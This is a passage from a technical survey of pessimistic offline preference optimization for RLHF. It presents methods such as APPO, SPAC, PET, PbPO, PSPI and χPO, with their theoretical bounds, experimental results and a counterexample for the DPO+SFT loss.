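where $h$ here counts the steps of a trajectory. This average uses only recorded states and actions. The policy update then uses $f$ directly, much as in ATAC. Both algorithms return the average policy.

The theorem requires that $\lambda$ exceed $C_{\text{tr}}$, the largest density ratio between the comparator's trajectories and the data. With $N$ comparisons, $U$ unlabelled pairs and $T$ rounds, the shortfall is at most of order

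$$C_{\text{tr}}\,\kappa\sqrt{\frac{H\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}}+RH\sqrt{\frac{\max\{HT\log(H|\mathcal F|/\delta),\ \log(H|\mathcal P|/\delta)\}}{U}}+RH\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{T}},$$

where $|\mathcal R|$, $|\mathcal F|$ and $|\mathcal P|$ count the candidate rewards, value functions and transition models, and $|\mathcal A|$ the actions. The three terms are the error of the best fit, the error of the adversary's search on finite data and the policy's regret. Halving the total error takes four times as many comparisons, the same rate as for FREEHAND. It also takes 16 times as many unlabelled pairs, where FREEHAND needs four times as many.

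The number of rounds required is unrealistic for language models. For responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, reducing the regret term to $0.1R$ takes about 10 million rounds, even ignoring the hidden constants.

In the experiments, Kang and Oh replaced both exact steps with gradient updates of neural networks. They used Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and computed the preferences from the true reward. The table compares APPO's success rates over five random seeds with those of a method that trains the same reward model and then runs implicit Q-learning, a standard offline algorithm.

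| Task | APPO, 500 pairs (%) | Standard, 500 (%) | APPO, 1,000 pairs (%) | Standard, 1,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | 53.5 | 10.1 | 59.0 | 8.5 |
| Button press with wall | 64.3 | 0.3 | 63.0 | 0.5 |
| Turn dial | 81.0 | 61.4 | 81.4 | 69.4 |
| Close box | 18.2 | 29.1 | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| Open drawer | 87.7 | 98.0 | 98.6 | 98.4 |
| Pull lever | 75.8 | 79.3 | 77.0 | 89.0 |
| Sweep | 26.8 | 87.0 | 17.4 | 87.5 |
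| Sweep into hole | 24.1 | 28.4 | 18.2 | 26.0 |

Each method wins eight of the 16 comparisons, and APPO averages 55% to the standard method's 50%. Implicit Q-learning is already conservative about actions outside the data, so the test doesn't isolate the value of pessimism about rewards. But it shows that a practical version of the game can compete with established methods.

### SPAC, one loss per round

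*Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) applies the game to language models. Its method, SPAC, uses the likelihood penalty with a suitable weight $\lambda$. In each round, the reward player minimizes the policy's lead plus $\lambda$ times the average likelihood loss, and the policy player updates the policy with multiplicative weights.

Nobody can compute the multiplicative update exactly over all texts, so Ji and colleagues use the same substitution as DPO. The update makes the reward equal to $f_\pi(x,y)=\tfrac1h\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}$ plus a constant for each prompt, where $\pi$ is the next policy. Searching for the worst reward and updating the policy then become one minimization:

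$$\pi_{t+1}\in\arg\min_\pi\ \frac1N\sum_i\Big[f_\pi(x_i,y_i)-f_\pi(x_i,y_i')-\lambda\log\sigma\big(f_\pi(x_i,y_i^+)-f_\pi(x_i,y_i^-)\big)\Big].$$

Here $y_i$ is a fresh response from $\pi_t$ and $y_i'$ comes from the baseline. Minimizing the loss makes the policy's responses less likely and the baseline's more likely. The loss also includes a DPO loss with $\pi_t$ as the reference policy. A single round with a very large $\lambda$ is DPO, and $\lambda=0$ gives pure imitation of the baseline.

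With $\lambda$ of order $\sqrt N$, Ji and colleagues bound the average policy's shortfall by a statistical term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ plus a term of order $R\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_1)/T}$. The statistical term is linear in the coverage coefficient only if the developer knows that coefficient when setting $\lambda$. The theorem assumes a fixed class of rewards, but the practical algorithm defines a reward as a log-ratio to $\pi_t$, so the class changes every round.

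The experiments test a different loss because a weight of order $\sqrt N$ was numerically unstable. Ji and colleagues put the adversarial term inside a log-sigmoid and set $\lambda=1$. The new term has the form of a DPO comparison in which the model's own response is always ranked below the average of the two recorded responses, even when it is better than both.

Ji and colleagues used SPAC to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for three rounds, each on a third of UltraFeedback. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 60.1 to 63.1, 64.4 and 64.5 after successive rounds. DPO on the full dataset scored 62.0. SPIN, an imitation method that corresponds to $\lambda=0$, peaked at 62.7 after one round and then fell to 60.6. Nearly half of SPAC's total gain came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The experiment used one random seed. It also didn't include DPO with a reference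 policy reset each round, so part of the gain over DPO may come from the repeated rounds. Ji and colleagues evaluated each round's policy separately, but the theorem covers the average policy. With $T=3$ and a KL divergence of 100, the regret term alone would be nearly six times the reward range.

### PET and the claim that KL regularization is unnecessary

Xu and colleagues' method, *Pessimistic Reward Fine-Tuning* (PET), simplifies the policy's side of the game by using *best-of-$n$* policies, which sample $n$ responses from a fixed model and return the one with the highest reward. For a given reward, no best-of-$n$ policy scores higher than the one that selects by that reward, so the policy's best response needs no training. PET starts from $\hat r$ and alternates between generating best-of-$n$ responses and taking a gradient step that lowers their scores relative to baseline responses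 while keeping a good fit to the preferences. Afterwards, the developer trains a policy on the finished reward model with PPO.

Xu and colleagues argue that this reward model is pessimistic enough to make a KL penalty unnecessary during PPO. A later version, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, repeats this claim and adds that PET removes most of the reward model's bias toward long responses. The main test used summaries from TL;DR and 1-billion-parameter models. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model compared the results with human summaries.

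| Reward model | With KL penalty: win rate (%) | KL divergence | Without: win rate (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PET | 36.0 | 11.6 | 40.8 | 114.0 |
| Ordinary | 40.2 | 9.2 | 7.2 | 192.6 |

Without a KL penalty, optimizing against the ordinary reward model led to a collapse, but optimizing against PET's did not. This is strong evidence that PET prevents the worst overoptimization in this setting. But PET without the penalty had an average win rate of 41.4% over two seeds, barely above the 40.5% for ordinary PPO with the penalty. In direct comparisons, PET's summaries won 57% of the time against ordinary PPO and 51% against DPO. On IMDB, where the task is to continue a film review positively, PET scored 98.3 in the first run, but its two-run average of 96.1 implies about 93.9 in the second, below DPO's 95.0.

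So the KL penalty was unnecessary in these tests, but they don't show that removing it is generally safe or helpful. Xu and colleagues tried only one KL weight, and a smaller one might have beaten both PET results. They also trained PPO for only one epoch, so a slower collapse could have gone unnoticed.

The theory doesn't cover the PPO step either, because the theorem compares best-of-$n$ policies only with one another. The KL divergence of such a policy from the sampling model is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 3.2 for the $n=64$ that PET used. The final PPO policy had a KL divergence of 114, so its good performance depended on the pessimism generalizing to responses far from those PET had trained on.

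Even for best-of-$n$ policies, the proof has a gap because it assumes that PET's reward is the worst one for the final policy. But PET picks the reward first, so this is guaranteed only at a saddle point, which may not exist. In the earlier example with responses S and T, picking the reward first led to T. If the second reward is the true one, T falls short of S by 5, but the proof's inequality allows a shortfall of at most 2.

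### Playing the game with new comparisons

*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) combines the game with online data collection. In each episode of its method, PbPO, an exploring policy looks for responses whose features differ from the previous policy's in directions the data cover poorly. A judge compares one response from each policy. The learner then solves the max-min problem over the confidence set, with the previous policy as the baseline. If the true reward stays in the set, no episode makes the policy worse.

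For rewards linear in $d$ features, the total regret over $K$ episodes is of order $\kappa d\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better than order $d\sqrt K$. The proof assumes that the constrained problem is solved exactly in every episode, so it doesn't cover alternating updates. It also doesn't show that pessimism helps. The exploring policy limits the uncertainty about every policy, so a greedy learner with the same data would have a regret bound at most about twice as large.

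The practical version of PbPO replaces the constraint with a likelihood penalty and takes several gradient steps on the reward model for each round of policy updates. The reward model is a linear layer on top of a frozen language model, which makes the reward player's problem convex. PbPO can therefore realistically get close to the worst reward in its class, unlike the other neural methods here.

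Jia trained 7-billion-parameter models for 300 episodes, with GPT-4 labelling 32 comparisons per episode, and averaged accuracy over five reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. Llama 2 scored 48.4% before preference training, 50.8% with online DPO, 57.1% with PbPO and 57.6% with a version of PbPO that uses token-level rewards. Qwen2 scored 63.6% before preference training, 67.2% with online DPO, 71.8% with PbPO and 72.4% with the token-level version. Fitting the reward first and then optimizing the policy, without the adversarial step, did significantly worse. This is better evidence for the game than SPAC's comparison because only one component was removed. But the gains are surprisingly large for a change in the training objective and need replication.

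### Signs of failure

Cycling is hard to see in training curves, because the policy can improve against the current reward model after every update and still return to old behaviour. A developer can detect it by having a fixed judge compare each saved policy with several earlier ones. During cycling, the scores successive reward models give to a fixed set of responses will also rise and fall repeatedly.

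A collapsed reward model no longer represents the preferences. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons falls toward 50%, and if it scores all responses about equally, its average loss approaches $\log2\approx0.69$. In PbPO, the reward model failed to learn when Jia set the weight on the likelihood loss to zero, because the remaining objective only trained it to lower the current policy's score relative to the previous policy's.

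When a policy is stuck at the baseline, its KL divergence from the baseline and its worst-case lead over it are both near zero. The usual cause is too much pessimism, as with the likelihood penalty that lacked a multiplier, but poor coverage of the baseline can have the same effect.

Training can also become unstable because the reward keeps changing. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) describes this problem in a music model whose reward came partly from a discriminator, a network trained to tell the model's output from real music. The remedy was to update the discriminator only once for every five policy updates at first, and later to adjust its updates to the model's progress. The no-regret argument instead requires the reward player to respond fully before each policy update. Small policy steps satisfy both requirements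 but make training take longer.

To check whether the reward player found the worst plausible reward for the final policy, a developer can freeze that policy and train new reward models against it from several starting points. If one fits the preferences about as well but gives the policy a much smaller lead, the original search missed it and the worst-case estimate was too high. Finding no such model is weaker evidence that the original search succeeded, because the new searches can fail in the same way.

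## Algorithms that need only standard fitting routines

The alternating methods work only if the reward player comes close to the worst plausible reward. Another approach starts from problems that existing software solves well, such as fitting a model by maximum likelihood, and treats each solver as an oracle that the algorithm can call. An *oracle-efficient* algorithm makes few calls and does little other computation. Jiang and Xie add that the oracle should be possible to approximate in practice and efficient to implement in simple cases, such as linear functions.

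Oracle efficiency says nothing about how hard the oracle's own problem is. The table lists four oracles, from the weakest assumption to the strongest.

| Oracle | What it returns |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | The reward that best fits the recorded comparisons |
| Least squares or weighted classification | The function or policy with the lowest total error or cost, for targets or costs that the algorithm supplies |
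| Likelihood plus a linear reward term | The reward that minimizes $\ell(r)+\alpha V(r,\pi)$ for a given policy $\pi$ |
| Worst-case value | The reward in the confidence set that minimizes $V(r,\pi)$ for a given policy $\pi$ |

The last two oracles solve the adversary's entire problem. In the satisfiability example, a single call to either would find a satisfying assignment, so an algorithm that uses them can be oracle-efficient even though the full problem is still NP-hard. A least-squares call can also contain this hard problem if the algorithm may make up targets, just as a maximum-likelihood call could once the data included a made-up comparison.

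### PSPI and the worst-case value oracle

*Pessimistic soft policy iteration* (PSPI), from *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), is for ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the learner observes rewards. The adversary chooses a critic $f(s,a)$ from a version space that contains every candidate with a small Bellman error on the data. PSPI starts from a uniform policy and repeats two steps for $K$ rounds:

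1. The oracle returns the critic $f_k$ in the version space that gives the current policy $\pi_k$ its lowest value.
2. The learner updates the policy in each state by multiplicative weights, using $f_k(s,a)$ as the reward.

This is the no-regret game from the previous section, with a critic in place of the reward, and it again outputs the average policy. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that PSPI's critic gives an absolute pessimistic value, whereas ATAC's gives one relative to the data-collecting policy. PSPI therefore lacks ATAC's protection against doing worse than that policy when pessimism is too strong.

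The guarantee comes from writing the shortfall of $\pi_k$ relative to a comparator $\pi^*$ as

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb E_{d^{\pi^*}}\big[f_k(s,\pi^*)-f_k(s,\pi_k)\big]+\mathbb E_{d^{\pi^*}}\big[\mathcal T f_k-f_k\big]+\mathbb E_{d^{\pi_k}}\big[f_k-\mathcal T f_k\big]\Big).$$

Here $d^\pi$ is the distribution of states and actions that $\pi$ visits, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\mathcal T f_k$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value that $f_k$ gives the next state under $\pi_k$. The average over $d^{\pi_k}$ measures how much the critic overestimates the learner's own policy, and pessimism keeps it at or below zero. The Bellman error over $d^{\pi^*}$ is small if the data cover the comparator. The remaining term is the policy's regret, whose average over $K$ rounds shrinks like $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal A|/K}$ for $|\mathcal A|$ actions. PSPI therefore needs the data to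 cover only the comparator, a condition called single-policy coverage.

PSPI needs more data than the exact max-min solution, whose error from $n$ recorded steps is of order $\sqrt{C\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)/n}$ for $|\mathcal F|$ critics, $|\Pi|$ policies and coverage $C$. PSPI builds each policy from up to $K$ critics, so there can be $|\mathcal F|^K$ policies, which multiplies this error by about $\sqrt K$. It also has a regret of order $1/\sqrt K$, and balancing the two gives $K\approx\sqrt n$ and a total error of order $n^{-1/4}$. By this count, halving the error takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for the exact solution. With preference data and known transitions, a learner could avoid needing this extra data, because the set of plausible rewards doesn't depend on the policy.

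PSPI also assumes *Bellman completeness* for every policy it might produce, meaning that $\mathcal T f$ belongs to the critic class whenever $f$ does. The exact solution needs this only for the comparator policy.

For linear critics, a penalized form of the oracle is a convex quadratic program. For neural networks, Jiang and Xie say its feasibility is unclear, because estimating the Bellman error requires an inner maximization. Practical versions update the critic one step at a time, so the guarantee no longer holds. An alternative called PEVI needs only regression and an error bar for each prediction. It subtracts the error bar from the prediction, much like the response-level penalty for linear rewards. Reliable error bars are hard to get beyond linear models, so PEVI is also hard to extend to neural networks.

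### Policies with their own parameters

PSPI updates the action probabilities in each state separately, but a neural policy shares its weights across states. *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (Li, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) studies this case, again with ordinary rewards. It focuses on the policy update and assumes an oracle that supplies the critic. Up to a tolerance, this critic doesn't overestimate the current policy's value and has a small Bellman error on the states and actions the comparator policy visits.

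They first replace $\log|\mathcal A|$ in PSPI's bound with the KL divergence of the comparator from the starting policy, as in the earlier bound for multiplicative weights. This makes the bound usable with very large or continuous action spaces.

Sharing weights causes a problem called *contextual coupling*. An update that helps in one state can hurt in another, and how often the comparator visits each state is unknown. Suppose two states appear equally often in the data, and the learner scores 1 lower than the comparator in the first and 1 higher in the second. The learner's average shortfall on the data is zero, but if the comparator visits only the first state, the relevant shortfall is 1, even though the data cover that state well.

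Li, Zhang and Jiang turn this into an impossibility result by constructing two contextual bandits, problems in which the learner sees a context and chooses one action. Any update rule that uses only statistics from the data distribution has constant average regret on at least one of them, even with unlimited data and exact critics. When RLHF treats a whole response as one action, the prompt is the only state, so RLHF avoids this obstacle if the training prompts come from the distribution on which the policy is evaluated.

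Their remedy is to require that the policy's parameters can represent the critic's *advantage*, $A_k(s,a)=f_k(s,a)-f_k(s,\pi_k)$. The learner chooses the direction $v$ of the parameter update by least squares, so that $v\cdot\nabla\log\pi_k(a\mid s)$ predicts $A_k(s,a)$ on the data. Squared errors can't cancel between states, so a small error on the data implies a small error for a comparator that the data covers well. If the best fit has a mean squared error of $\epsilon$, the regret keeps a term of order $\sqrt{C\epsilon}$, however much data there is.

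A second update minimizes the worst average error over all reweightings of the data by a factor of at most $C$. The problem is convex, and its remaining error is never larger than that of least squares, but the learner has to know $C$ reasonably well. When the data come from the comparator, the update amounts to imitating it. In a small simulated problem of this kind, the second update approached the comparator's performance, while least squares levelled off below it.

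These results reduce the policy's side of the game to standard fitting. The critic's side still depends on the pessimistic oracle.

### One classification call for contextual bandits

*Oracle-Efficient Pessimism* (Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins, 2023) gives a method for contextual bandits with ordinary losses that needs no adversary. Each data point records a context $x_i$, an action $a_i$, its loss $\ell_i$ between 0 and 1, and the probability $\mu(a\mid x_i)$ that the logging policy gave each action. Dividing each loss by the probability of the action taken gives an unbiased estimate of any policy's average loss, but the estimate is noisy for policies that favour actions the logging policy rarely took.

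An earlier pessimistic method adds a multiple of the estimate's standard error. This penalty depends on the whole dataset at once, so a standard classifier can't minimize it. Wang and colleagues replace it with a *pseudo-loss*,

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sum_a\frac{\pi(a\mid x_i)}{\mu(a\mid x_i)},$$

which is linear in the policy's probabilities. With weight $w$ on the pseudo-loss, the whole objective is a *cost-sensitive classification* problem, in which a classifier pays a separate cost for each possible label. The cost of action $a$ in context $x_i$ is

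$$\frac{\ell_i\,\mathbf 1\{a=a_i\}}{\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}+\frac{w}{\mu(a\mid x_i)}.$$

One oracle call solves the problem. If the shares in the running example were logging probabilities, a weight of 0.01 would add 0.02 to the cost of A and 0.52 to the cost of C.

If the weight is well chosen, the resulting policy's loss exceeds that of any policy $\pi$ by at most a term that depends on $\pi$'s pseudo-loss and shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, plus a term of order $1/N$. The bound doesn't require a correct model of the losses. It is weaker than the bound for the standard-error penalty, and the $1/N$ term still depends on the worst-covered policy in the class. The method did better than learning without pessimism across a wide range of simulated problems built from four classification datasets.

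The single call may also be hard to compute, because exact cost-sensitive classification tends to be NP-hard, as Wang and colleagues note. They rely on the good heuristics that exist for it. The method also does not transfer directly to language models. It needs numerical losses instead of comparisons, and the logging policy's own pseudo-loss equals the number of possible actions, which is extremely large when each action is a whole response.

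### χPO and the link function

For a policy that always gives the same response, the pseudo-loss equals the coverage coefficient $C^\pi$ from the first section. Averaging $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the policy's own responses instead of summing it over all possible ones gives $C^\pi$ for every policy, and this average is 1 for the reference policy however many responses there are. Huang and colleagues build their method for preference data, *χ²-preference optimization* (χPO), on this quantity. It is equivalent to the χ² divergence,

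$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-1\Big)^2\Big]=\frac{C^\pi-1}{2}.$$

χPO starts from the usual objective and penalizes both divergences, with weight $\beta$ on each. Write $z=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The combined penalty averages $\tfrac12(z-1)^2+z\log z$ over reference responses, and the derivative of this function is $z+\log z$. At the optimum, the reward therefore satisfies

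$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\phi(z)+\text{a constant for each prompt},\qquad \phi(z)=z+\log z.$$

The constant cancels within each pair, as it does in DPO, and substituting into the likelihood loss gives

$$\mathcal L_{\chi\text{PO}}(\pi)=-\sum_i\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}_{2R}\big[\beta\phi(z_i^+)-\beta\phi(z_i^-)\big]\Big).$$

Here $R$ is the reward range, and the clipping keeps each gap between $-2R$ and $2R$. The only other change from DPO is the extra $z$ in the *link function* $\phi$. The logarithm is still needed because a pure χ² penalty can push a probability to exactly zero, where the formula for the reward fails. The logarithm's weight can be much smaller without changing the guarantee.

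χPO needs one likelihood-style fit, with no second player and no search for a worst reward. With an unrestricted policy class, it fits the same $\hat r$ as DPO and differs only in how it turns $\hat r$ into a policy. With the running example's shares as the reference policy and $\beta=0.05$, DPO's policy answers C 86% of the time, while χPO's answers A 89% of the time and C 11%. Under χPO, C becomes more likely than A only when $\beta$ falls below about 0.009, compared with 0.08 under DPO's KL penalty alone.

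### Why the χ² penalty is enough

A reward model learns from pairs of reference responses, but the learner needs it to be accurate on the responses of a new policy. Let $\Delta(x,y,y')$ be the error in the fitted reward gap between two responses, and let $\varepsilon$ be its root-mean-square size on reference pairs. Reweighting the first response and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}|\Delta|=\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}|\Delta|\Big]\le\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}.$$

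The χ² divergence thus limits how much the error can grow. The KL divergence is far less sensitive to rare responses. Suppose a policy assigns probability 1/2 to a response whose reference probability is $e^{-20}$, or about two in a billion. Its KL divergence is only about 9, but its $C^\pi$ is about 120 million.

Huang and colleagues show that the χPO policy $\hat\pi$ maximizes its own fitted reward minus the penalty. The fit can overestimate $\hat\pi$ by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}$, while the penalty subtracts about $\beta C^{\hat\pi}/2$. The difference is at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$ for any $C^{\hat\pi}$, so the data don't have to cover the learner's policy. The drawback is that the penalty also applies to the comparator.

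Their Theorem 3.1 puts the two effects together. With $n$ comparisons and probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's expected true reward falls short of that of any comparator $\pi^*$ by at most order

$$V_{\max}e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\beta\,C^{\pi^*}+\frac{V_{\max}^2e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta n}.$$

The theorem assumes the Bradley–Terry model, pairs drawn from the reference policy, a policy class that contains the best policy for the penalized objective, and implicit reward gaps of at most $V_{\max}$. It doesn't need the convexity that the DPO+SFT guarantees rely on. With the best $\beta$ for a given comparator, the whole bound has the same order as its square-root term. A developer who doesn't know $C^{\pi^*}$ can set $\beta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, but the bound then grows linearly with $C^{\pi^*}$ instead of with its square root.

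No choice of $\beta$ protects DPO in the same way. Huang and colleagues describe a problem in which a bad response has reference probability $1/(2n)$, so there is a substantial chance that the data never include it, even for large $n$. If the fit overrates this response, DPO avoids it only when $\beta$ is at least about $1/(2\log n)$, and that much regularization distorts the policy even when the fit is right. χPO can use a smaller $\beta$, of order $1/\sqrt n$.

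The bound is still loose. The number of comparisons grows with $e^{4R}$, which is about 490 million for $R=5$, while FREEHAND's corresponding factor was 22,600. The coverage coefficient also doesn't account for structure in the rewards. A comparator that always gives one response of reference probability $e^{-100}$ has $C^{\pi^*}=e^{100}$, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for it. The penalty is also strict for long texts. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.01$, the exact solution can't multiply any response's probability by more than about 96, which keeps its KL divergence from the reference policy below 4.6.

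The Bradley–Terry assumption matters too. If preferences can be cyclic, a natural goal is the policy with the best worst-case win rate against any other. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage isn't enough to guarantee finding such a policy, even with only two candidate preference models. They give an iterative version of χPO that uses only regression, but the data must cover policies that do well against each possible policy, not just the best policy.

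### A summarization test of χPO

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR summaries, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates against a fixed baseline, averaged over three seeds, with standard errors.

| $\beta$ | Epochs | χPO (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
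| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At their best settings, the two methods are indistinguishable. χPO is more robust to bad settings, since it doesn't collapse at the smaller $\beta$, where DPO does. Part of this advantage comes from comparing the methods at equal $\beta$, where χPO has DPO's penalty plus another one. A fairer test would also run DPO at larger $\beta$. χPO still overoptimizes, as its win rate at $\beta=0.05$ drops by 8 points between two and four epochs.

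### What fitting routines buy an online learner

In every round, an optimistic learner such as VPO or XPO solves a likelihood problem with a value bonus, which is the optimistic counterpart of the third oracle in the table. Hu, Qian and Simchi-Levi (2026) show in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency in Policy Optimization* that weaker oracles can be enough when the learner collects its own data, though their results concern ordinary rewards.

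These algorithms use two oracles. An *offline estimation oracle* fits a model of rewards and transitions to independent samples. Maximum likelihood is one such oracle when the model class is finite. A *planning oracle* finds the best policy for a fitted model, with an added log-barrier term that encourages exploration. Many earlier methods need an *online* estimation oracle, which must stay accurate while the learner's own choices determine the next data point. Researchers know how to build online oracles for only a few function classes, which don't include deep networks.

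The learner works in long segments, so it can use the offline kind. Within a segment it draws every policy from one fixed mixture, so the trajectories are independent, and it refits only when the segment ends. For finite sets of states and actions, regret over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps grows like $\sqrt T$, the best possible rate. If the learner knows $T$ in advance, it makes on the order of $H\log\log T$ calls to each oracle, and otherwise $H\log T$. Most earlier methods call both oracles about $T$ times. The closest predecessor made few estimation calls, but its planning calls also grew with the number of actions and the square of the number of states, which is a factor of 100,000 for 100 states and 10 actions.

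Hu and colleagues extend the method to infinitely many states when rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The number of calls stays the same, but regret grows like $T^{3/4}$. Ignoring constants, reducing the average shortfall to 0.01 takes 100 million episodes instead of 10,000.

Other online methods still assume an oracle that measures uncertainty. *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation* (Li and Zhang, 2026) starts from a pretrained value function and improves it with new data, also with ordinary rewards. Its *bonus oracle* estimates, within a constant factor, how much two functions that nearly agree on the data can differ at a new point. For the rewards in the satisfiability example, the oracle must determine whether any two of them disagree about U, which is as hard as the original problem.

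## Which guarantees survive each relaxation

If the true reward is in the confidence set, the exact max-min policy has four guarantees. Its worst-case value is a valid lower bound on its true improvement over the baseline. Its shortfall relative to any comparator depends only on how well the data cover that comparator. This shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. The policy is never worse than the baseline in KL-regularized value. But nobody knows how to compute this policy for a neural reward model, and every practical substitute weakens at least one guarantee.

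### From the exact set to a trained model

*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) says that the approach of Zhan and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues has single-policy guarantees but is impossible to implement. That is fair for FREEHAND but too strong when rewards are linear in known features, because a convex solver can then find the policy and all four guarantees hold. If the features come from a trained network, the true reward may lie outside the ellipsoid however large its radius.

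The minimum over a short list of trained reward models is trivial to compute, but the lower bound and the baseline guarantee hold only if the true reward is a weighted average of those models. No theory ensures this when the models are neural networks. The single-policy coverage guarantee also requires the models to agree about comparator policies that the data covers well.

Replacing the constraint with a penalty weakens the lower bound and the baseline guarantee by $\zeta/\alpha$. The $1/\sqrt N$ rate still holds, but the coverage coefficient appears squared in the proven bound.

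Swapping the max and the min removes the search for the worst reward and gives the DPO+SFT loss. The penalized guarantees carry over if the reward class is compact and convex-like. Without these conditions, all of them can fail, as a counterexample below shows. The guarantees for alternating updates don't require the convexity condition, but they do require the reward player to find the worst reward in every round, and they apply to the average policy rather than the last one.

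χPO keeps single-policy coverage and the $1/\sqrt N$ rate without convexity. The reference policy has a coverage coefficient of 1, so the bound also limits how far χPO can fall below it, though not to zero. What χPO lacks is a lower bound on the policy's value.

Plain DPO has no single-policy guarantee, which *SquareχPO* (2025) attributes to its lack of pessimism. The accuracy of the reward estimate isn't the problem, since *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) shows that DPO amounts to logistic regression, the same fit that pessimistic maximum likelihood starts from, when the policies' log-probabilities are linear in known features up to normalization.

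The table compares the main offline methods. Here $N$ counts comparisons, $U$ counts unlabelled pairs and $T$ counts rounds.

| Method | Class the proof covers | Coverage in the error bound | Rate | What the learner must solve | Unproved step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREEHAND | Any bounded reward class containing the truth | $C_r$ | $N^{-1/2}$ | Max-min over the confidence set | Solving it for networks |
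| Pessimistic maximum likelihood | Rewards linear in known features | Comparator's feature norm | $N^{-1/2}$ | A convex program | That a network's features are good enough |
| PEPO | Finite sets of prompts and responses | $\sqrt{C^*}$ | $N^{-1/2}$ | One modified DPO fit per member | Networks, few members, token-level sampling |
| Penalized max-min | Any bounded reward class containing the truth | $C_r^2+1$ | $N^{-1/2}$ | Max-min with a likelihood penalty | Solving it for networks |
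| DPO+SFT | As above, but also compact and convex-like | $C_r^2+1$ | $N^{-1/2}$ | One policy loss | Convexity for networks |
| Offline VPO | Rewards linear in known features | Comparator's feature norm, plus a term for the learned policy | $N^{-1/2}$ if that term stays bounded | One policy loss | Extension to networks |
| APPO | Reward, value and transition classes containing the truth | $C_{\text{tr}}$ | $N^{-1/2}$, $U^{-1/4}$ | A non-convex minimization per round | That gradient steps find the minimum |
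| SPAC | Reward class with an unusual extra condition | Single-policy coefficient | $N^{-1/2}$, $T^{-1/2}$ | A DPO-like loss per round | The modified loss used in practice |
| χPO | Policies with bounded implicit rewards, including the best regularized one | $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$ if tuned, otherwise $C^{\pi^*}$ | $N^{-1/2}$ | One likelihood fit | That training finds the best fit |

Huang and colleagues point out the unusual condition in SPAC's row, which requires every policy in the class to have a partner in the class such that the scaled log-ratio of the two equals the reward, up to a constant for each prompt.

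No method in the table has a rate faster than $N^{-1/2}$. Faster rates are possible in related problems, as in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026). Forward KL is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which the SFT term also penalizes when the reference policy is the baseline.

### A counterexample for DPO+SFT

Huang and colleagues prove that without convexity, the DPO+SFT loss can fail to give a single-policy guarantee. Their example has two equally common prompts, four responses and two candidate rewards. The reference policy generates the data and serves as the baseline. The rewards on the second prompt are as follows:

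| Response | Reference probability | Reward 1 (true) | Reward 2 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | $1/2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $a_1$ | $1/(2N)$ | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| $a_2$ | $1/(2N)$ | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $a_3$ | $(N-2)/(2N)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the first prompt, the reference probabilities are the same, and both rewards give $a_0$ a small value $v$ and everything else 0. The policy that always answers $a_0$ is well covered, since its probabilities are at most twice the reference policy's.

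The two rewards disagree only about $a_1$ and $a_2$ on the second prompt, so they fit the data equally well if no comparison on that prompt includes either response. Huang and colleagues show that the data contain neither response with probability at least 6%. Counting only the second prompt raises this figure to about 37%.

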